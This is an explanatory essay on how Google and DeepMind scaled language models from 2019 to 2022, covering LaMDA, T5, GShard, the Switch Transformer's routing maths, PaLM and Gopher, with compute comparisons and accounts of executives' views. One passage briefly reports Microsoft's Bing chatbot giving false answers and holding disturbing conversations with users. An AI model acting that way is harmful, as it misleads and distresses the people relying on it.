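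The technical paper, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), came out in January 2022 and describes models with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters. Training the largest took 57.7 days on 1,024 TPU v3 chips and used 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP, more than GPT-3 needed, according to the paper. The compute and parameter count imply that the model processed about 430 billion tokens, a small part of the 2.81 trillion that Google had collected.

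| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | about 430 billion | 3.6 × 10²³ |

LaMDA used about three times as much compute as Meena, which looks like a steady increase for a company already training models on this scale. But the parameter count rose 53-fold while the number of training tokens fell by more than 90%, which brought LaMDA's ratio of parameters to tokens close to GPT-3's. Thoppilan and colleagues cite GPT-3 and OpenAI's scaling laws, along with Meena, as inspiration. Most likely, Google was going to build a larger chatbot anyway, and OpenAI's work influenced the ratio. It's unclear when Google trained the 137-billion-parameter version, so the timing can't confirm this or rule it out.

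The paper also helps explain why Google was cautious. Raters found that larger versions gave more sensible, specific and interesting replies, but increasing size alone did little to improve safety, which covered problems such as harmful suggestions and unfair bias. Thoppilan and colleagues had expected this because the training text contains both safe and unsafe examples. Larger models made fewer unsupported factual claims, but they still did much worse than people.

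The team improved the model by fine-tuning it on ratings from paid workers. LaMDA learned to score its own candidate replies, discard those that seemed unsafe and rank the rest for quality. It also learned to check facts with a search tool before answering. The ratings amounted to less than 0.001 percent of the original training data, yet they raised the share of sensible replies to 92.3 percent. The paper estimates that a model without fine-tuning might have to be at least hundreds of times larger to do as well.

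After all this, 73 percent of LaMDA's replies that made factual claims had support from a known source. In a test where LaMDA played the role of Mount Everest and taught facts about the mountain, about 30 percent of its replies included facts that raters couldn't trace to a known source. Google had good reason to worry about unsupported claims, because people rely on it for answers.

### Caution or disbelief

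De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in late 2021, before the paper came out. Pichai had personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but would not promise to release it. That November they incorporated Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to invented characters. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

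Pichai's request suggests that Google saw value in the technology. So does the decision to train LaMDA with more compute than GPT-3 after the company had refused to release Meena. Google kept declining to release its chatbots but still paid to train a larger one. Shazeer's complaint was also about products. After he rejoined the company in 2024, he told Fast Company that Google "developed and owns much of the technology behind the LLM revolution".

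The executives had several motives for caution, which are hard for an outsider to separate. Employees told Fox Business that a bad public demonstration could hurt Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of parent company Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. A startup with no such business had much less to lose. The executives' stated concern about safety may have been both sincere and convenient. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired in 2022 after he claimed LaMDA was sentient, said the company had considered a release that May but dropped the idea when his claims caused controversy internally. If he is right, Google was still weighing a release two years after Meena and gave it up for fear of embarrassment.

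Some of the worries turned out to be reasonable. In February 2023 Microsoft had to restrict its new Bing chatbot after users reported false answers and disturbing conversations. Fortune (2025) describes a lawsuit in which a mother blames a Character.AI chatbot for her teenage son's death. The suit also names Alphabet, and her lawyers claim that De Freitas and Shazeer developed the underlying technology while working on LaMDA at Google. These allegations concern the kind of harm a cautious executive would have had in mind.

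The refusals are therefore poor evidence that Google doubted scaling. The hardware is better evidence of how committed it was. Google trained LaMDA on 1,024 TPU v3 chips, the same number and type it had used for Meena in December 2019. LaMDA used three times as much compute because Google ran the chips for almost twice as long and its software got about 60 percent more work out of each one. Shazeer had asked for a supercomputer in 2018, and Google gave the chatbot team one large enough to exceed GPT-3's compute. But it did not give the team a bigger one for LaMDA, which a company that had made scaling its top priority probably would have done.

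## Google's text models from T5 to PaLM

While one group at Google worked on chatbots, others built translation systems and general-purpose text models. Noam Shazeer worked on at least three of these models as well as on the chatbot Meena. The series began with T5 in October 2019, seven months before the GPT-3 paper. Google then published two sparse models that had several times as many parameters as GPT-3 but took far less compute to train. PaLM, a dense model that took eight times as much compute as GPT-3, followed in April 2022.

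### T5 and the question of extra compute

T5 treats every language task as turning one text into another. It can take an article and write a summary, or take two sentences and write a word that states whether the first implies the second. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes its training. The team took a huge collection of cleaned-up web pages, cut out 15 percent of the tokens in short runs, and trained the model to fill in the gaps. Then they fine-tuned it on particular tasks.

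The team also ran an experiment on scaling. Starting from a 220-million-parameter model trained on 34 billion tokens of text, they asked: "You were just given 4× more compute. How should you use it?" The options were to train the same model for longer, train a larger one, do some of both, or train four separate models and average their predictions.

| Use of the compute | GLUE | SuperGLUE | English to German |
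|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no extra compute | 83.3 | 71.4 | 27.0 |
| Same size, four times the training | 85.3 | 74.7 | 27.1 |
| Twice the size, twice the training | 86.2 | 77.2 | 27.5 |
| Four times the size, same training | 85.9 | 78.0 | 27.5 |
| Four separate models, averaged | 84.8 | 71.7 | 28.1 |

GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tests, and the last column is BLEU, a standard score for how closely a translation matches a human one. Every use of the compute helped, but on the understanding tests the larger models did better than the small model with more training. Doubling both size and training worked about as well as quadrupling size alone. This result is closer to the balance DeepMind recommended in 2022 than to OpenAI's advice from early 2020, though a fourfold increase is too small to decide between them.

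The T5 team introduced this experiment by citing the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods which exploit more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Advocates of scaling often refer to this argument. The team wrote that recent results suggested it might also hold for language.

They then trained five sizes of T5 on about a trillion tokens each. Average scores on SuperGLUE rose with every step:

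| Parameters | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|
| 60 million | 63.3 |
| 220 million | 76.2 |
| 770 million | 82.3 |
| 3 billion | 86.4 |
| 11 billion | 88.9 |

The previous record was 84.6, and people score 89.8. The largest model set records on 18 of the 24 tasks the team tried. The team called the increase to 11 billion parameters the most important factor in its results. According to the paper's list of contributions, Shazeer ran these final experiments.

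T5's gains came from better training methods as well as from size and data. When the team trained the 220-million-parameter starting model on 30 times as much text and changed nothing else, its SuperGLUE score on the development data rose by 2.5 points. Their improvements to the training method added another 1.7 points. T5 set no records in translation, where the best systems used more specialized techniques.

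The T5 team had good evidence for scaling and said so, but they discussed it under the heading "The inconvenience of large models". They expected further scaling to be promising as hardware kept getting cheaper, but they also asked other researchers to find ways to get better results from cheaper models. One approach they listed was conditional computation, in which a network uses only some of its parameters on each input. Google's next two large text models both used it.

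### How a sparse model routes its tokens

Shazeer and several colleagues had published a modern version of this idea in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, one part relates the tokens to one another and another part, the feed-forward network, processes each token separately. In a sparse transformer, some layers have many feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one. Each expert has its own parameters, and a small component called the router selects which experts process each token.

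By the time a token reaches such a layer, the model represents it as a list of numbers, x. The router multiplies x by a table of trainable weights, W, to get one score for each expert:

h(x) = W · x

It then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. For expert i, out of N experts:

pᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ(x)) / [exp(h₁(x)) + … + exp(h_N(x))]

Suppose there are four experts and their scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The formula turns these into 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The router sends the token only to the experts with the highest values, and the other experts do no work on it. If Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the output of the layer is

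y = Σ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts only.

Google's Switch Transformer routes each token to a single expert, so the output here would be 0.64 times the first expert's output. Google's earlier GShard model routes each token to up to two experts and rescales their router values to add up to one, which gives 0.73 times the first expert's output plus 0.27 times the second's.

Multiplying by p allows the router to learn. Since p affects the output, the training procedure can calculate whether a higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and adjust W accordingly. In 2017, Shazeer and his colleagues had assumed that a router must compare at least two experts to learn. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) found in *Switch Transformers* that using one expert was enough and saved computation.

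A router without any further constraint tends to send most tokens to a few favorites, which leaves the other experts untrained. It also causes a practical problem, because the experts sit on different chips and each has room for only so many tokens at a time:

capacity = (tokens in the batch / N) × capacity factor

A capacity factor of 1.25, for example, leaves each expert a quarter more room than it would need if the router spread the tokens evenly. Tokens that don't fit skip the expert and pass unchanged to the next layer. To keep this rare, the designers add a penalty to the model's ordinary loss:

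balance loss = α × N × Σ fᵢPᵢ, summed over all N experts

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that the router sends to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average of pᵢ over the tokens in the batch. Fedus and colleagues set α to 0.01. With four experts and an even spread, every f and P is one-quarter, and the penalty is 0.01. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the penalty is 0.04. Training therefore pushes the router toward an even spread, and in the paper's experiments usually fewer than 1 percent of tokens failed to reach their expert.

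This lets a designer add experts, and so parameters, with almost no extra arithmetic per token. One version of the Switch Transformer has 395 billion parameters and does the same number of operations on a passage of text as the 11-billion-parameter T5. Another has 1.6 trillion parameters but does about one-seventh as many operations, because its layers are narrower and fewer. But the chips need enough memory for all the experts, must constantly pass tokens to one another, and may run into numerical problems when the router's choices change abruptly.

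### GShard

GShard is software for splitting a giant network across thousands of chips. In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) used it to train a series of sparse models that translate 100 languages into English. The largest had 600 billion parameters, with 2,048 experts in every second layer. The paper came out in June 2020, a month after GPT-3, but Google had already trained the model in April, so the model can't have been a response to GPT-3.

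The team compared its models with 100 separate translation models, one for each language, and with a single dense model. A TPU core is half of a Google TPU v3 chip, and a core-year is one core running for a year.

| System | Parameters | TPU core-years | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate translators | 0.4 billion each | 29 | 30.8 |
| One dense model | 2.3 billion | 235 | 36.9 |
| Smaller sparse model | 37 billion | 6 | 39.0 |
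| Largest sparse model | 600 billion | 22 | 44.3 |

The largest sparse model translated much better than the dense one, for less than a tenth of the chip time. The difference in arithmetic was much smaller. By the 6ND rule, the dense model needed roughly 1.7 × 10²² operations, while Google reports 1.3 × 10²² for the sparse one. Most of the reduction in chip time probably came from chips spending less time idle. The dense model's 96 layers were spread over many chips, an arrangement in which chips must often wait for one another. The gain of seven points in translation quality for about the same arithmetic is better evidence for sparse models than the reduction in chip time.

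Enlarging the sparse model 16-fold, from 37 billion to 600 billion parameters, took only 3.6 times as much compute. Adding experts brought diminishing returns. In a series of shallower models, going from 128 to 512 experts per layer added 3.3 points, and going from 512 to 2,048 added 1.3. The team also trained a trillion-parameter version but ran into numerical problems and left its results out.

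Lepikhin and colleagues called scaling "a sure-fire approach for better model quality" and saw no sign that the improvement was leveling off. But they doubted that anyone could go much further with dense models, because the cost of training them grew faster than their size, "making training massive models impractical". OpenAI had shown a month earlier that a dense model with 175 billion parameters was practical for a lab willing to pay for it. The Google team wanted "cost-effective solutions for scaling" and had found one.

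### The Switch Transformer

In January 2021, Fedus and colleagues brought sparse routing to general text models. They built on T5's design, simplified the router and trained versions with 395 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Unlike the GShard paper, theirs was clearly written with GPT-3 in mind. It cites GPT-3 and OpenAI's scaling laws as proof that large-scale training works, and describes the project as "Inspired by the success of model scale, but seeking greater computational efficiency". The team hypothesized that adding parameters helps even when the amount of computation per token stays the same. They answered "Yes, and by design!" to the question of whether the model was better just because of its "sheer parameter count".

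With the same computing resources, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model reached a given loss four times as fast as the 11-billion-parameter T5. Its loss was 1.096 after 250,000 training steps, while T5 needed 500,000 steps to reach 1.095, and each of T5's steps also took longer. Among smaller models, the speed-up over T5 was up to sevenfold.

These gains carried over only partly to actual tasks. After fine-tuning, the 395-billion-parameter model beat T5 on general-knowledge questions, scoring 47.5 percent on TriviaQA against T5's 42.9. On SuperGLUE, which depends more on reasoning, it scored 87.5 against T5's 89.3, though it had been trained on only about half as much text. The 1.6-trillion-parameter model scored lower than the 395-billion one on a reading test, 87.7 against 89.6, even though the two predicted text about equally well. Though smaller, the 395-billion model used several times as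 much computation on each token. Unlike the larger model, it sometimes became unstable in training, so the team stopped before the full million steps T5 had received.

The team presented both versions as ways to get more from a fixed budget. A lab that wanted the most capable model regardless of cost would have concentrated on the version that used more compute and gave better results. The team also showed how to use a large sparse model to train a small dense one with up to 99 percent fewer parameters, while keeping about 30 percent of the improvement. This technique matters mainly to a company that has to run the model cheaply for many users.

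### What a trillion parameters cost

Three months later, Patterson and colleagues at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, reported the compute, chips and energy used to train these models and GPT-3. They wanted to correct exaggerated estimates of AI's carbon emissions. They had access to Google's internal measurements, and OpenAI supplied figures for GPT-3.

| Model | Date of training | Parameters | Share used on each token | Chips and days | Compute (FLOP) |
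|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | September 2019 | 11 billion | 100% | 512 for 20 days | 4.1 × 10²² |
| GShard | April 2020 | 619 billion | 0.25% | 1,024 for 3 days | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Switch Transformer | October 2020 | 1.5 trillion | 0.1% | 1,024 for 27 days | 8.2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 100% | 10,000 for 15 days | 3.1 × 10²³ |

(The chips differ: Google's models ran on TPU v3 chips and GPT-3 on Nvidia V100s.)

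The Switch Transformer has about nine times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it uses only about 1.5 billion of them on any one token, while GPT-3 uses all 175 billion. Training Switch therefore took about a quarter of GPT-3's compute, and training GShard took about 4 percent. The figure for Switch may be too high, because it is twice the figure for T5 even though Switch did only a seventh as much arithmetic on each passage. For both figures to be right, Google would have had to train Switch on about 14 times as much text as T5.

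Meena (1.1 × 10²³ FLOP) and the three Google models in the table took a total of 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about four-fifths of what OpenAI used on GPT-3 alone. This total covers only the final runs of models Google chose to publish, so the company certainly used more compute on language models overall. Still, the published runs don't show the steady growth in compute expected of a company already committed to scaling. Google used less compute for Switch in October 2020 than for Meena in December 2019.

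Measured by electricity use, these projects were small for Google. Training Switch took 179 megawatt-hours, about 0.0015 percent of what the company used in 2019. Training GPT-3 would have taken about 0.01 percent.

### Whether sparse models count

Branwen thought GShard should not count as a rival to GPT-3. In a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he calls sparse models "not comparable" to dense ones and argues that it had always been cheap to train models with billions of parameters of some kind. He thinks the extra parameters in a sparse model do little. He compares such a model to a few hundred shallow models glued together, and says it probably does not learn the same interesting things as a dense model with the same parameter count.

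He was right about the size comparison. By Patterson and colleagues' figures, GShard was a small project next to GPT-3. The largest Switch Transformer's weaker result on the reading test also fits his broader point that a high parameter count means less in a sparse model than in a dense one. But "little" understates what the extra parameters did. They made the Switch Transformer learn four times as fast as T5, and they made GShard translate far better than a dense model that did a similar amount of arithmetic. Sparse designs have since become common among leading language models.

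Branwen also uses the footnote to draw a conclusion about what Google believed, and that conclusion is weaker. The people who built GShard and Switch accepted that larger models were better and were trying to make them affordable. Looking for a cheaper way to scale is a normal way to take scaling seriously, especially for a company that runs its models for so many users. Patterson and colleagues cite Nvidia's estimate that 80 to 90 percent of machine-learning work in data centers is running models, not training them. A dense model of GPT-3's size would have been a poor fit for most of Google's products in 2020.

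Even so, Google's use of the savings supports part of Branwen's case. A team whose model learns four times as fast can match an old result with a quarter of the compute, or use the same compute to train a much better model. Google mostly did the first, whereas a company convinced that scaling would lead to general intelligence would have done the second and increased the compute as well. Branwen also suggested that Google tolerated GShard because something like it could go into Google Translate. That is plausible, since GShard was a translation model trained on Google's own collection of translated web pages, but it fits Switch less well, because Switch was a general text model with no obvious product. After PaLM appeared, Branwen acknowledged that Google had moved a long way toward scaling, but still considered sparse models a distraction that had slowed it down.

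### PaLM

Google announced PaLM (Pathways Language Model) on April 4, 2022. It is a dense model with 540 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and Synced's *Google Trains a 540B Parameter Language Model With Pathways, Achieving ‘Breakthrough Performance’* (2022) reports that Google trained it on 780 billion tokens. The 6ND rule gives the compute:

6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

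That is eight times as much as GPT-3, seven times as much as LaMDA and about 30 times as much as the Switch Transformer. Google had trained Meena, GShard, Switch and LaMDA on 1,024 TPU v3 chips each. For PaLM it used 6,144 of the newer and faster TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours, and 3,072 of them for another 336 hours, according to *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022), a study that used the same data center. Shazeer had proposed a supercomputer-sized effort in 2018, and PaLM went well beyond what he had sketched.

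Google uses the name Pathways for both a plan and a piece of software. It announced the plan in 2021, with the aim of building "a single model that could generalize across domains and tasks while being highly efficient", according to Google's PaLM announcement as reprinted by Predictive Analytics World. The software coordinates training across several pods, Google's name for large blocks of TPU chips with their own fast connections. Google described this software publicly in March 2022, and Synced presented PaLM as a test of it "scarcely two weeks later". But PaLM's training took 64 days, so it must have begun by the end of January, and Google must have planned it before then.

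The plan for a single general model was a real change, since T5 needed separate fine-tuning for each task, GShard only translated, and Meena only chatted. Google engineers Narang and Chowdhery (2022) open the company's announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, by crediting GPT-3 as the first to show that large language models can learn from a few examples, the ability Google was now trying to improve. Any paper on the subject would have had to mention GPT-3 by then, but not necessarily to give it this credit.

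PaLM was also a dense model, although Google had spent two years showing that sparse models needed less compute. Like GPT-3, it had too many parameters for its compute. It was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind had just found that about 20 was best. By DeepMind's rule, Google could have made better use of the same compute by training a model of around 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. DeepMind published its finding in March 2022, too late to influence PaLM's training. Although the two labs had the same parent company, Google Research had made its largest investment in a language model to date on the older assumption about how to divide compute between parameters and data.

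### Why a larger dense model took Google so long

PaLM came 22 months after GPT-3, but Google had trained a model of similar scale before then. LaMDA used slightly more compute than GPT-3, and Google had a 137-billion-parameter version by September 2021, when it published a model that other researchers had built from it. The work may have started even earlier. Patterson et al. mention that some Google colleagues, after reading drafts of their April 2021 paper, moved the training of a large language model to a data center with cleaner power. This may well have been LaMDA, because Thoppilan et al. report that its electricity was far cleaner than that of the earlier Google models they compared it with. If so, Google was training a model on the scale of GPT-3, or about to, within a year of the GPT-3 paper.

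Google could have started sooner. The 1,024 chips it gave the Meena project, running at the speed they reached there, would have completed GPT-3's compute in 84 days. Iulia Turc, a former Google Research software engineer who had worked on language models such as BERT and on a project close to LaMDA, told an outside researcher that labs like Google clearly had the resources to build an equivalent of GPT-3 even before OpenAI did. But, Turc added, "it's unclear to me whether it would have been a priority." Turc knew the research groups from the inside and had no obvious reason to flatter Google, but may not have been told why managers assigned chips as they did, and claimed only to be unsure.

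The models are better evidence about priorities. Before PaLM, each Google team had a goal other than building the largest possible general model. The T5 team compared training methods, and Patterson and colleagues note that the team stopped training when accuracy was good enough rather than as high as possible. The GShard team wanted better translation, and the Switch team wanted lower costs. All of them used scale as one tool among several. This is consistent with Branwen's description of Google Brain as practical, but not with his claim that the lab lacked interest in scaling.

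The division of chips among so many teams can explain only part of the gap between Google and OpenAI. Google trained several large models separately, with different designs and data, when it could have combined them into one. Four projects in a row each used 1,024 chips, which looks like a standard ration, though there was also a technical reason, since a full TPU v3 pod had 1,024 chips and using more than one pod was difficult before Pathways. But even combined, the four published runs from September 2019 to October 2020 would have used less compute than GPT-3. To match OpenAI, Google would have had to devote more compute to language models as well as stop dividing it among projects.

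Hardware and software help explain the timing of PaLM. In April 2021 Google was still installing TPU v4 chips, and it needed the Pathways software to use more than one pod efficiently. A model of PaLM's size would have been much harder to train in 2020. But a model of GPT-3's size needed neither the new chips nor Pathways, since Google trained LaMDA on a single pod of the older chips.

The sparse models may also have delayed a large dense one by making it look wasteful. Researchers who could get the benefits of more parameters with little extra compute had a weak case for requesting ten times the compute. Shazeer may be an example. In 2018 he asked for a supercomputer to train a large dense model, but the work he published in 2020 and early 2021 was on sparse models designed to avoid that expense. He may have settled for what Google would pay for, or he may have thought at the time that sparse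 models were the better route. His 2025 talk emphasizes the proposal that turned out to be right, and both he and Google now have an interest in a story in which the company's researchers foresaw what happened.

Google's work on sparse models also helped it build dense ones. It trained LaMDA with GSPMD, a more general successor to the software behind GShard. By the time Google decided to build much larger dense models, its engineers had already split networks across thousands of chips and knew what problems arose. That helps explain how Google went from using a quarter of GPT-3's training compute in October 2020 to using eight times GPT-3's compute in early 2022.

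Google trained T5, Meena and GShard before GPT-3 appeared, so GPT-3 was not what started it scaling language models. But the compute it used for them did not grow during 2020, which suggests it was not yet committed to making them as large as it could. The evidence best fits a company that had long built fairly large models for practical reasons and sharply increased their compute after GPT-3. LaMDA used slightly more compute than GPT-3, and PaLM then used eight times as much as GPT-3, so Google was doing more than matching a rival's model once. PaLM was also trained on several times more chips than any language model Google had published before.

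## DeepMind's Gopher

In November and December 2020, shortly after Google trained the sparse Switch Transformer, DeepMind trained Gopher, a dense language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher used more compute than GPT-3 and did better on most tests. DeepMind finished it seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper and 16 months before Google announced PaLM. But DeepMind did not announce Gopher until December 8, 2021, so for a year outsiders judged the lab without knowing it had overtaken GPT-3.

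### How the project began

DeepMind began scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, according to Geoffrey Irving, who is listed last of 80 authors on the Gopher paper, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher. Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, later told an outside researcher that the work began soon after his move and that "GPT-3 did add an organizational push."

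Irving wanted large language models for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. In debate, a method he had helped devise at OpenAI, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. The hope is that people can judge an argument about a question they could not answer alone. Related methods break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. All of these methods require an AI that can follow a discussion in ordinary language, so testing them requires a very capable language model. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021), the paper that describes Gopher, calls the development of safe AI "a central motivation of our work".

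Branwen and the other forum writers of 2020 had not considered this motive. They mostly assumed that a lab would build a huge language model because it expected the model to lead to general intelligence or wanted a better product. A safety researcher could want the most capable model available while still unsure whether it would lead to either.

Irving is a good witness, having taken part in the work and given GPT-3 some of the credit. But Irving did not say how large a model DeepMind had in mind before May 2020. A team planning a 10-billion-parameter model could also have said it was scaling up. The other models in the Gopher series range from 44 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and Gopher itself is 40 times larger than the largest of them, so the series can't show whether DeepMind was aiming for hundreds of billions of parameters before OpenAI reached that scale.

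Without Irving's testimony, the dates of Gopher's data collection and training would also fit a project that began in June 2020 almost as well as one that began in 2019. DeepMind assembled MassiveText, Gopher's training text, in November 2020. Training then took 920 hours, or 38 days, in November and December, so it must have begun by about November 23, less than six months after the GPT-3 paper. In that time a new team would have had to gather and clean 10.5 terabytes of text and write software to split the model across thousands of chips. That would have been fast but not impossible. Meta, Facebook's parent company, later built a copy of GPT-3 in about 11 weeks, though it could use published software and learn from other labs' experience.

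Some of Gopher's design probably came from OpenAI. DeepMind used GPT-2's network design with two modifications and trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3. It could have used more text, since its MassiveText dataset held 2.35 trillion tokens, nearly eight times as many. Rae and colleagues write that GPT-3 achieved the gains that the scaling laws had predicted. Most likely, DeepMind already had a team and a purpose, and GPT-3 helped the team get the chips for a much larger model. It is harder to estimate how much sooner Gopher arrived as a result.

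DeepMind had also hired someone who was at OpenAI when it built GPT-2. Labs that recruit each other's researchers can learn what their rivals believe without reading an outside essay.

### Compute and chips

By the 6ND rule, Gopher's training took

6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP

Gopher used 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-3, because the two models processed the same number of tokens and Gopher had 280 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. It also used about three times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, based on the OpenAI estimate that Branwen had cited as proof of DeepMind's resources.

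Rae and colleagues report a higher figure, 6.3 × 10²³, because they counted every operation the chips performed. During training, a computer normally stores the intermediate results of the forward pass for use in the backward pass. Gopher was too large for this, so DeepMind discarded many of them and recalculated them later. This saved memory but added 33 percent to the arithmetic without training the model any further. Dividing by 1.33 gives 4.7 × 10²³, close to the result of the 6ND rule. Comparing the higher figure with OpenAI's 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3 makes it look as if Gopher took twice as much compute, which overstates the difference.

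DeepMind trained Gopher on TPU v3 chips in a Google data center in Georgia. Google used the same type of chip for its own language models before PaLM, so Gopher's chip time can be compared directly with theirs.

| Model | Chips | Days | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 512 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Meena | 1,024 | 30 | 31,000 |
| GShard | 1,024 | 3 | 3,000 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,024 | 27 | 28,000 |
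| LaMDA | 1,024 | 58 | 59,000 |
| Gopher | 4,096 | 38 | 157,000 |

Gopher used more than twice as much chip time as T5, Meena, GShard and Switch combined. DeepMind put enough hardware for several projects into one general-purpose model, which the Google teams had not done. The parent company's chips were evidently available in 2020 to a team that could justify using them for this.

DeepMind trained Gopher on four pods of chips more than a year before Google described its Pathways software. This casts doubt on one excuse for Google's smaller models, that using more than one pod was difficult before Google had Pathways. The model's parameters and the records needed to update them filled 2.5 terabytes, while each of a chip's two cores had 16 gigabytes, so the team had to spread even one copy of the model over at least 160 cores. Within each pod, the chips shared the work of each of its layers.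 Between pods, the team used pipelining, a technique Google researchers had described in 2019. Each pod held a consecutive group of layers and passed its results to the next, and the pods worked on different pieces of text at once so that none had to wait long. Pipelining took up 9 percent of the chips' time in the later, more efficient part of the run, a modest overhead for using four times the hardware and one that Google's own teams could have accepted too.

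### What Gopher did better

Rae and colleagues tested Gopher on 152 tasks. It outperformed the best earlier language model on 100 of the 124 tasks where they could make a comparison, or 81 percent. The earlier models included GPT-3, Jurassic-1 from the Israeli startup AI21 Labs (178 billion parameters), and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia (530 billion).

Gopher's largest gains came on tests of knowledge and reading. On exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 60 percent, compared with 43.9 percent for GPT-3 and an estimated 89.8 percent for human experts. Another test, RACE, uses multiple-choice reading exams written for schoolchildren, on which random guessing scores about 25 percent.

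| Model | Parameters | Middle-school exams | High-school exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller DeepMind model | 1.4 billion | 25.0 | 26.0 |
| Smaller DeepMind model | 7.1 billion | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 58.1 | 46.8 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 75.1 | 71.6 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia's model | 530 billion | not reported | 47.9 |
| Paid human raters | – | 85.1 | 69.4 |

DeepMind's smaller models were trained on the same text and the same number of tokens but did little better than guessing, so size mattered a great deal. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Microsoft and Nvidia model was almost twice as large as Gopher and scored 24 points lower. MassiveText was carefully filtered and contained a lot of books, which probably helped Gopher. An ensemble of much smaller networks, fine-tuned for this one test, scored 90.5 on the high-school exams, so anyone who needed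 a program for a single task still had little reason to pay for Gopher.

To measure the effect of size alone, the team compared Gopher with the best of the smaller models in its family on all 152 tasks. Gopher's score was more than 25 percent higher on 79 tasks and up to 25 percent higher on 57. It showed no gain on the remaining 16. On a test of identifying figures of speech, accuracy rose from 16.8 percent to 52.7 percent.

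Scale helped least in mathematics, logic and common sense. Gopher did worse than some smaller models on abstract algebra and high-school mathematics. It also scored slightly below the larger model from Microsoft and Nvidia on three well-known tests of common sense. On a fact-checking test, larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at telling false claims from those with too little evidence to judge. Rae and colleagues took this to mean that the larger models knew more facts but did not understand misinformation more deeply.

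The Gopher team thought it unlikely that scale alone would bring breakthroughs in certain kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning, though they allowed that new abilities might appear in larger models. Branwen had conceded the same weak point in the argument for the scaling hypothesis, that a network might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. But the team did not share Branwen's confidence in simply enlarging the same design. They called their reliance on the standard transformer "likely a transitory stage" before more efficient designs. They had already tried one kind of sparse training, which saved nothing overall, and had more success with a model that looks up relevant passages in a database as it writes.

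So the people who built the most capable language model of 2020 accepted the modest claim about larger models but doubted the strong hypothesis. They still trained a model with more compute than GPT-3, and such a project therefore did not require believing the hypothesis.

### What DeepMind's leaders thought

Branwen had attributed DeepMind's lack of interest in scaling mainly to Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive. Sebastian Mallaby, who met Hassabis often over almost three years, describes Hassabis's views in the biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026). In an excerpt published by UX Magazine, Mallaby writes that DeepMind's founding business plan rejected the idea "that language is intelligence expressed".

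Hassabis gave Mallaby two reasons for having doubted language models. The first was the grounding problem. A program may store the sentence "A dog has legs" without being able to connect the word "legs" to anything in the world. Hassabis used to ask himself how much a person would know after reading all of Wikipedia. He thought they would know quite a lot, but perhaps not that a dropped glass will smash, or what it feels like to lift one. He thought a machine would have to learn such things by acting, through a robot body or in a simulation.

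His second reason was the variety of human life. Hassabis assumed that people could behave in so many ways that all the text on the internet would cover only a tiny fraction of them. He would once have guessed that describing the possibilities would take something like 10⁵⁰ bits. He now puts the number of possible human experiences at around 10¹³, because the roughly 14 trillion words on the internet seem to capture most of them. He thinks he badly overestimated the variety, though both figures are loose and they measure different things.

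Neither doubt conflicts with the scaling laws. Hassabis could have accepted that every doubling of a model's size lowers its loss and still expected that a model trained only on text would never become generally intelligent. That was a serious position in 2019, when nobody had trained a model large enough to test it.

DeepMind's preferred method was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to do more of whatever earns a reward. It had worked in Atari games, Go and *StarCraft II*. Mallaby told UX Magazine that around 2017 the lab built Gaia, a simulation of a natural landscape, hoping that programs would learn there from an irregular world, as evolving humans had. But tasks such as picking an apple proved too complicated. A program could make millions of attempts without earning a reward, and so had nothing to learn from. DeepMind lacked the computing power to overcome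 this. Gaia was the lab's own attempt to solve the grounding problem, and it ran into trouble just before OpenAI released the first GPT in 2018.

Even so, Hassabis was not impressed by the first GPT or GPT-2, and thought that line of work was a dead end. He and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's approach as "all brute force and no intelligence", according to Mallaby's book. Hassabis was also skeptical of the transformer, according to a summary of Mallaby's interview with the podcast Hidden Forces.

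In the UX Magazine interview, Mallaby says Hassabis "reversed his position in 2020 when GPT-3 came out" because he could no longer dismiss its answers as regurgitation. Hassabis concluded that text written by people who live in the physical world contains a good description of that world.

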